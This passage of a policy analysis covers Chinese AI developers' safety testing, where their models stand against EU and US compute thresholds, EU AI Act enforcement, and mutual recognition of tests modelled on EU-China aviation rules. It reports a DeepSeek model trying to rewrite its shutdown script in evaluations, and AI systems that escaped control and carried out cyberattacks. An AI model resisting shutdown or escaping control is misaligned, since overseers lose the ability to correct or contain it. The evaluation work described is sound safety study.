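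Chinese companies have reasons to withhold test results. Publishing a finding that a model is good at hacking could bring questions from the CAC and new restrictions from Washington, and no Chinese authority would penalise the company for withholding it. American developers face some of the same risks, but California requires the large ones to publish.

The timing makes it harder to choose between the two readings. Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by scholars, calls this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. Zhipu's delay followed in August, the reports on ByteDance and Moonshot in October, and DeepSeek's outside assessment in November. The companies may have been responding to Xi's remarks before any regulator turned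 them into a rule. They may equally have been reacting to the American models and incidents that caused alarm elsewhere that summer.

The compliance reading probably describes most Chinese developers up to early 2026. It no longer fully describes Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have since looked for dangers that no regulator required them to check. There is too little public evidence to say whether it still describes the other companies.

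### The argument from scarce chips

Another defence of Chinese developers is that American export controls leave them short of chips, so testing and safety research compete with training for the same computers. The shortage is real but not absolute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce its own in large numbers. However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

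Testing also takes a small share of a large developer's budget. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of a serious programme of dangerous-capability tests at about $25 million, which is at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train OpenAI's next major model. The cost doesn't fall in proportion for a smaller company. If a Chinese developer spent $500 million on a model, the same programme would add 5 per cent, which a start-up would notice. But the essay also reports that, according to people at AI labs, most of the burden would come from things like complexity and staff, which export controls don't restrict.

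The argument works better for safety research, which can involve training many experimental models. It doesn't explain why a company wouldn't publish results from tests it has already run, because publishing them takes no chips.

### Evidence that would help to decide

The most useful step would be for companies to publish the date of each test along with its results. Outsiders could then see whether a company had tested for dangerous capabilities before launch or only after someone asked. The 22 models whose results appeared after launch would be a good place to start, because the companies may have tested them before launch and published the results later.

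Fixes in later models can also indicate whether a developer tests its own models. When outside evaluators find a serious weakness in one model, they can check whether the next version fixes it. Concordia AI did this and found that DeepSeek's safety had improved substantially since April. A developer that fixes weaknesses before any outsider has reported them is very likely doing its own testing.

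Biological risk would be a better test than hacking of whether Chinese developers address dangers without official pressure. Officials already worry about cyberattacks, so a company that restricts a model's hacking skills may simply be anticipating what they want. Official pressure over pathogens has been much weaker. Guardrails have a large effect on biological risks in DeepSeek's model, and if DeepSeek built them itself, it was working on a danger that the content rules do not mention. A decision to delay or withhold weights because of biological tests would be stronger evidence.

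In June 2026, Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. If a Chinese company builds one, it will have to decide how long to test the model, who gets early access, and how much to publish before anyone can download it.

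## Whether Western law already binds Chinese developers

If a Chinese company builds a model on a par with Mythos and lets customers in Europe use it, the company will have duties under the EU's AI Act, whatever Beijing requires. California's and New York's laws can also apply to foreign companies, but probably no Chinese developer meets their high thresholds yet.

### When the EU's rules apply

Article 2 of the AI Act, which ETO AGORA reproduces, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market once it first becomes available in the EU, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it. DeepSeek would therefore fall under the Act by posting weights that people in the EU can download, even if it had no office there. Only the EU's Court of Justice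 can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on this reading.

Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the EU AI Act. The Commission also applies the Act to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a Chinese company uses only for research in Hangzhou would probably not be covered.

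Article 54 of the EU AI Act, *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there. The representative acts under a written mandate, which the AI Office can ask to see. Officials then have someone in Europe to contact, but the Act's fines apply to the provider, not the representative.

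Open-source developers are exempt from appointing a representative and from most of the technical paperwork. To qualify, they must publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that allows free use and modification, and they may not charge for the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a Chinese developer of such a model needs a representative even if it releases the weights for free.

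A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a clear exclusion can shift the provider's duties to a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market.

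### How much computation Chinese models use

The six-operations rule of thumb shows how close Chinese models come to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. The same calculation works for later models whose developers published both figures.

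| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | At least 94% |

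DeepSeek V4 Pro is too close to the threshold to tell from the estimate whether it is above or below. With 49 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens, and DeepSeek has said only that it used more than 32 trillion. The estimate also covers only the main training run, whereas the Act counts cumulative computation. Post-training that used about 6 per cent as much computation as the main run would be enough to put the model over the threshold. DeepSeek released an updated version in August, which probably involved more training.

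Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, equates the 10^25 FLOP threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters and concludes that Chinese frontier models above that size are subject to the full set of duties. The Act contains no such rule. A model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, but most large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Zhang's test would include DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, although its training compute fell far short of the threshold.

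### Capable models below the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. Chinese developers would have a reasonable case, since most of their models trail the American leaders by some months. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

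The Commission can designate a model below the threshold under criteria in the Act that include its benchmark results, the size of its training data, and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This test works well for hosted services but badly for open weights, because people who download a model don't have to register with anyone.

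Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would be a stronger candidate for designation than DeepSeek V4 Pro because of its hacking skills. Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro less dangerous than its strongest rivals. If GLM-5.3 used about as much computation as GLM-5, only designation would bring it into the EU's strictest category. The Commission would then have to show that the model's abilities are equivalent to those of the leading models, which would require testing and could lead to a dispute with the company. A computation threshold is cruder, but it requires the developer to start the process.

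### California and New York

California's law makes no exception for foreign companies. New York's law will apply to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so a large Chinese developer with customers there could fall under it.

Both states set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its main training run would have reached 10^26 operations only with about 463 billion active parameters, far more than comparable Chinese models use.

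The revenue test divides the Chinese companies differently. Alibaba's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, so it would count as a large developer as soon as it trained a big enough model, as would ByteDance and Tencent. Zhipu and MiniMax each reported revenue of less than $50 million for 2024, so they would have had to grow more than tenfold in 2025 to pass $500 million. Below that figure, most of California's duties would not apply to them even if they trained a big enough model.

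A state court would also need jurisdiction over the company, which usually depends on whether it deliberately does business in the state. Selling access to customers in San Francisco would probably be enough, but it is less clear whether posting free weights on a public website would be. For now the question is mostly theoretical, because no Chinese model with published computation figures meets the threshold in California's law. The legislature could change that by lowering the threshold or by letting the state designate models below it, as the Commission can.

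### Chinese companies and the EU's codes

In September 2026, the European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list. TechInformed had noted their absence when the first companies signed in August 2025.

They must still show by other means that they comply with the Act. DeepSeek could start with its policy, which defines risks much as the EU code does, but it would still have to give the AI Office notifications, incident reports and documents.

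Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Zhang counts about 190 signatories and names only one Chinese company among them, Lenovo. The cost of labelling is unlikely to be the reason, since Chinese law already requires companies to label such content at home. Zhang suspects that developers face pressure from both Beijing, which may restrict exports of their models if they promote the weights in Europe, and European regulators, who will examine them case by case if they stay out of the codes.

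The export controls China proposed in October support only part of this explanation, since they would mostly not apply to open-source releases and online access. But they could affect a Chinese company that runs a restricted model on European servers to keep customers' data in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) describes the AI Office's new powers. Since 2 August, officials can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

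They used the first of these on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign AI providers in the EU, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

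The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the developers but confirmed that some develop the most advanced models. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal requests. Chinese developers may have been among the companies questioned, but no public account identifies one.

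The Commission has openly pressed only American companies. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as the Act's first real test. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards.

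This focus probably reflects where the known incidents happened more than any leniency towards China. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs. A Chinese developer that concealed a similar incident would attract less attention, but it could be breaking the Act if the model had systemic risk.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. By October the Commission faced criticism in Brussels over the pace and resources of enforcement, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports. New complaint channels could help. A European company that builds on a Chinese model can report a developer that withholds the required documentation, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially.

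### Companies without assets or staff in Europe

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not replying. The maximum fine for violating the main duties is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so any company with turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million. But a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce an EU fine, so the Commission would need to find assets or income in Europe.

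European privacy regulators have already had trouble enforcing their rules against foreign companies. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office, about €90 million in total and have struggled to collect. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

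DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority opened a case over how the company warned users about false answers, and closed it around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments. European regulators can therefore influence a developer that wants European users, even if they cannot collect a fine from it.

The influence of Western laws will vary by company. Alibaba has the most to lose, since it sells cloud services in Europe and works with Siemens, which is adding Qwen models to its industrial software. A start-up that releases its model weights for free and earns nearly all its money in China has much less reason to respond to EU regulators.

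Chinese law may also stop a willing company from answering fully. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing counts the AI Office as such a body, a developer might need permission to send it the results of testing its model for biological-weapons risks.

### Weights that other companies host

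When a German cloud company downloads a Chinese model and offers it to customers, the Chinese developer normally remains the provider. The host becomes the provider of a modified model only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Article 2 covers importers and distributors of AI systems but not of models, so the host doesn't take on the developer's duties by bringing the weights into Europe. The Commission can reach the host, but the host has few duties, and the Commission may be unable to enforce the developer's duties in China.

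An order to withdraw the weights would not affect copies that Europeans already had. This limits the EU's power over American open weights as well, but Meta has offices, customers and revenue in Europe that the Commission can threaten.

Open weights make testing easier. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are already trying these models on their own secure infrastructure. The AI Office could also download a model, test it for dangerous capabilities without the developer's cooperation, and use the results to decide whether to designate the model. To test a closed model, it would need the provider to grant access.

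### Training figures that nobody can check

Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, but outsiders can only estimate how many tokens it was trained on or rely on the developer for that number. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba published the token count but neither the weights nor the number of active parameters. Whether the model passes the EU threshold depends on that missing number. With 36 trillion training tokens, it would pass at about 46 billion active parameters.

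The open letter that Uuk summarises, from three civil-society groups and their allies, urges the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. American companies could also misstate how much computation they used, but Chinese developers have an additional reason to keep it private. The AI Office can request documents describing the computing resources and energy used in training. A developer that trained on restricted Nvidia chips would risk exposing that to the US government by answering accurately.

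## Whether there is a basis for mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's safety tests or approvals in place of its own. This saves regulators work, and companies don't have to repeat the same tests for every market. The European Commission can ask a Chinese developer how it trained and tested a model, but it has few ways to check the answers inside China. A Chinese authority could check them there, but the Commission would have to trust that authority.

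Governments can adopt it in parts. From the least demanding to the most, they could:

1. use the same terms and risk categories
2. use the same test methods
3. accept each other's test results
4. accept each other's approvals

China and the EU share most of their risk categories, and China and the United States share some. Neither pair has a public agreement that builds on this overlap, although the United States and China have said they will compare how they test models.

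### What each step requires

Sharing risk categories only requires both sides to use the same words for the same dangers. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four risks as the EU code, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. There is less overlap with Washington because the June 2026 executive order deals only with cyber capabilities. The US and Chinese governments don't even use the same name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements about a new forum they agreed on in September. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release, but officials deciding whether an incident calls for an alert will need more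 precise terms.

Test methods count as shared if two competent testers, given the same model, would get about the same result. To do so, they must agree on much more than the questions. One test in Concordia AI's November assessment of a DeepSeek model checked whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them. A European laboratory and a Chinese one could therefore run this test honestly and get rates that differ more than threefold, if one tested the bare model and the other tested the hosted service with guardrails.

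Concordia AI runs the same benchmarks on Chinese and Western models, so researchers can evidently agree on methods, but governments have not done so. The American cyber benchmark will be classified, and CAICT has not said when it will test for all the frontier risks in its own benchmark.

To accept another country's test results, a regulator must trust the tester's competence and independence and know which model was tested. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, according to AI Safety in China, so a European official could not use them to judge a particular model even if they trusted CAICT. American results have also become harder to get. The Asia Society cites reports that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to stop publishing evaluations while agencies implement the executive order.

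Accepting each other's approvals is the furthest off, because both sides would first have to issue approvals that cover the same risks. A Chinese filing number is not evidence of whether a model could help create pathogens or escape human control, and there is no Western approval of frontier models for China to recognise.

### The aviation agreement

The EU and China already recognise some of each other's safety decisions in aviation, where mistakes can kill hundreds of people. They initialled an agreement in December 2017 and signed it on 20 May 2019 (European Sources Online, *Agreement on civil aviation safety between the European Union and China*). It came into force on 1 September 2020 (Sampson, 2020, *EU and China agreement on aviation standards comes into force*). The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018) contains the full text.

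Each side acts through one technical agency, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). A manufacturer obtains a certificate from its home authority, and the other authority either accepts it automatically or validates it. Under automatic acceptance, the other authority treats the foreign certificate as equal to its own without a technical investigation. Under validation, it reviews the product and issues its own certificate. How closely it reviews the product depends on its experience with the other authority and the manufacturer, and on the nature of the design.

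| Certificate | European certificate in China | Chinese certificate in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate, which approves a whole design | Validation | Validation |
| Major repairs and less significant major changes | Automatic acceptance | Validation |
| Standard equipment | Validation on paper, within three to five weeks | Validation, with a lighter review for some items |
| Minor changes and repairs | Automatic acceptance | Automatic acceptance |

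The agreement therefore favours European certificates. The two sides will rely on each other to different degrees during a transitional period, for which the agreement sets no end date. The terms on manufacturing are more equal, and each side generally accepts the other's system for certifying and inspecting factories.

Neither side has to accept the other's safety standards. When EASA validates a Chinese aircraft, it applies European standards, but it may not demand more than it would of a similar European product. It should also rely as far as practicable on tests and inspections the CAAC has already carried out. The CAAC, in effect acting on Europe's behalf, has to certify that the aircraft meets EASA's requirements.

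The two agencies assessed each other before the signing and concluded that their systems were compatible enough. Each must keep legal powers over its industry, enough qualified staff, documented procedures and a regular inspection programme. They continue to assess each other, may take part in each other's internal quality checks, and must ensure that manufacturers give both access. If one agency doubts the other's competence, the two consult and can then take the matter to a joint technical board and finally to a committee of the two governments.

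Both sides also keep the power to protect their own public. Each decides how much safety it wants and can act immediately against a product it reasonably believes is unsafe, as long as it explains its reasons to the other side within 15 working days. Either side can suspend acceptance after consultations and 30 days' notice if the other breaks its obligations, or leave the agreement with six months' notice.

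The C919, a Chinese airliner meant to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, shows how much checking remains under the EU's aviation safety agreement with China. China certified the aircraft in 2022, and it began carrying passengers the next year. In April 2025 EASA's director said that European certification would take another three to six years, according to AviTrader's *EASA* (2025). Air Data News reports that two European test pilots flew the aircraft from Shanghai late that year. China also has an aviation safety agreement with the United States, but Fortune (2024) noted that a smaller Chinese jet, the ARJ21, still had no American certificate after eight years in service. A similar agreement on AI would probably reduce testing only slightly for the first few models, and more for later updates and for products from developers the regulator already knew.

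### What AI lacks by comparison

The aviation agreement works through "competent authorities", government bodies with a legal right to assess products and take enforcement action. The EU has a small one for frontier models, the AI Office, but China and the United States have none. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the specialists who know how to test models lack power and don't work at the agencies that have it.

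In the United States, CAISI has the testers but cannot regulate anyone, and its position is unstable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has a small staff for them and has not traditionally played a large part in AI policy.

China's gap is different. The CAC has legal power over public AI services but has mostly used it to regulate content. The institutes that understand frontier risks cannot compel developers to do anything, and they don't seem to have the links with security agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the army. A European or American official looking for a Chinese equivalent of EASA would have to deal with several bodies at once.

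There is also no agreed standard for what makes an AI model safe. Aviation regulators can build on decades of accident investigations and on the Chicago Convention of 1944, whose annexes help define the scope of the EU-China agreement. AI regulators have no agreed limit on how much help a model can give with a pathogen. California lets each developer set its own thresholds, so even a perfectly reliable Chinese laboratory would have no Western limit to test against.

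An aircraft type certificate applies to a fixed design. The manufacturer can make minor changes easily because engineers can usually tell that a new seat cover, for example, won't affect how the aircraft flies. AI developers can't tell as confidently which updates are minor, as the jump in hacking skills from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. A mutual recognition agreement for AI would need an easy-to-run test for whether an update is large enough to require a new review, and no accepted test exists.

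Regulators can also ground an aircraft after an accident. A government can trust a foreign certificate partly because it has the right to act against the product if it proves unsafe. Openly released model weights can't be recalled, so a government would have to be right when it first accepted the certificate.

In aviation, both sides had a commercial reason to agree, since Airbus delivers many aircraft to Chinese airlines and China wants to export the C919. American developers sell little AI in mainland China, so they would gain almost nothing if Beijing accepted their test results. Chinese developers, who want customers abroad, have more reason to favour an agreement.

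### Foreign assessors under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU, but for products other than frontier models. Some high-risk AI systems need a check by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products before they go on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body in another country can do these checks if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The Commission should actively pursue such agreements, according to a recital (a passage explaining the law's purpose) reproduced in Springlex's *Article 39 Conformity assessment bodies of third countries* (2024).

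Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a Chinese testing laboratory could one day certify a high-risk system for the European market. It could not certify a DeepSeek model this way, because Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems and frontier models don't go through notified bodies. Article 92 instead lets the AI Office evaluate frontier models itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.

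A Chinese evaluator might apply to be one of those experts, but the conditions are strict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires officials to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Concordia AI would have trouble qualifying to assess a DeepSeek model soon, because DeepSeek paid for its November assessment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may also have trouble, because it trains its own models. The rule does not single out China, since the same conditions would count against a Western evaluator with an OpenAI contract, but it does exclude many of the most experienced people.

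### Reasons to try

AI Safety in China reports that on 31 March 2026, at the first meeting of the AI safety working group of the Chinese standards committee TC260, Zhou Bowen called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. His proposal was about results, not approvals, so Western governments could agree to it without accepting the CAC's decisions about what a chatbot may say. But TC260 did not include the proposal in the priorities it published four days later, and no Western government appears to have taken it up.

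The overlap in risks is growing, which makes such a project more useful than it would have been in 2024. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because neither government wants third parties to gain these abilities.

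The United States and China also have a renewed channel for discussing AI. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed under the second Trump administration. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes this as the promised end of a two-year freeze.

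On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. In a November speech, Bessent added that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

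Each of these has a counterpart in the aviation agreement, which requires the two sides to share accident information and keep each other informed of their rules. Exchanging testing practices could lead to shared methods. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The Asia Society attributes the failure of the Geneva talks mainly to their reliance on diplomats and White House staff, without institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over frontier models, and the new talks could fail for the same reason.

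### Obstacles

Some American analysts doubt that Beijing wants an agreement for the sake of safety. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. If McGuire is right, any test result from a Chinese state institute would be suspect. But recognition does not have to depend on good faith. In aviation, the EU and China audit each other repeatedly and can suspend acceptance. An AI audit, however, would require access that neither government now seems ready to grant.

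Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. The Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily read this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. That suspicion has grown since the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. An evaluator also sends a model thousands of prompts and keeps the answers, so an honest evaluation could look much like distillation to the developer.

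Beijing has similar worries about American testing. Under US rules from January 2026, Nvidia chips for Chinese customers must pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's account reports that the testing requirement increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

Secrecy is a harder problem for some risks than for others. A good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon contains information about building nuclear weapons. The aviation agreement protects trade secrets and limits data exchange to what a review needs, but those protections would not be enough for such a test. Governments could instead keep their test questions secret and tell each other only whether a model had passed an agreed limit. Each would then have to trust the other's result without seeing how the other reached it. Shutdown tests are easier to share because their details would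 be of little use to a terrorist.

China's content tests raise an objection of principle to mutual recognition. No European or American authority could require a model to uphold Core Socialist Values, or treat its refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square as evidence of safety. AI testing could follow the practice in aviation, where each side tests against the importing side's standards. A Chinese laboratory could then use an EU method to test a model for pathogen and cyberattack risks, and leave the political questions out of its report.

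China could object to Western values in the same way. In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and spread them around the world. Fudan University's account describes this as an attempt to shape global norms, and Chinese officials are unlikely to recognise tests that they see as part of such an attempt. A project limited to narrow technical questions, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw without help, would give both sides less to object to.

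### A DeepSeek model in Europe

Suppose DeepSeek trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. The CAC accepts the filing for the chatbot. DeepSeek's ethics committee places the model in the middle tier, L2, for cyberattacks and approves the release of the weights. Once people in the EU can download the model, the AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to it. The AI Office decides to evaluate it and asks DeepSeek for its documents.

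| Document | What the AI Office could learn | What it would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| CAC filing and content tests | Sources of training data; how often the chatbot breaks Chinese content rules | Whether the model is dangerous in any of the EU code's four areas |
| Model card | Which risks DeepSeek tested and why it released the model | The full results |
| Internal tests and red-line analysis | What the model can do without service filters, and how much risk DeepSeek thinks remains | What the model can do after someone trains away its refusals |
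| Ethics committee's decision | Who approved the release, and on what evidence | Whether an independent body would have agreed |
| Outside assessment, if DeepSeek commissions one | Findings that DeepSeek could not change, if the terms match those of November 2026 | Anything that the tester's access did not allow it to check |

The internal tests would be the most valuable of these and the hardest to get. Article 92 lets the AI Office question a provider about its testing and safeguards in a "structured dialogue" before demanding access to the model. DeepSeek might need Beijing's permission to answer in full.

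With the results in hand, the AI Office would not have to repeat every test. Suppose DeepSeek submits 20 results, and four of them make the model look much safer than it is. If officials choose five tests at random and run them again, the probability that they include at least one of the four is

1 − C(16,5) / C(20,5) ≈ 0.72

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten reruns the probability rises to about 96 per cent. The AI Office could therefore do half the work and still be very likely to discover that something was wrong. EASA applies the same logic when it relies on Chinese tests and examines some parts of a design itself. With open weights, such spot checks are easier than in aviation, where EASA had to send pilots to Shanghai.

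Reruns would not reveal dangers that DeepSeek had never tested for. The AI Office would need to run at least three sets of tests from scratch:

- biological, chemical and cyber tests on a copy that its own staff had retrained to stop refusing
- tests on radiological and nuclear weapons, which DeepSeek's policy leaves out
- manipulation tests in European languages, if DeepSeek had tested only in Chinese and English

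The Commission would also want to examine the hosted chatbot with its filters. Its July 2026 regulation lets officials demand the same access as the company's employees and require the company to switch off any logging that would record the officials' activity. In urgent cases, the regulation also lets the Commission order a provider to stop offering a model before it opens formal proceedings, if an infringement seems likely at first sight.

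The AI Office could do all this without an agreement with China, because it would use Chinese documents as evidence and draw its own conclusions. An agreement would mainly help with timing. EASA completes its review before an aircraft enters service in Europe, but the AI Office would probably start testing this model only after people had downloaded it. If the EU and China had agreed on methods and trusted a laboratory in China to apply them, that laboratory could run the European tests while DeepSeek was still deciding whether to publish the weights.
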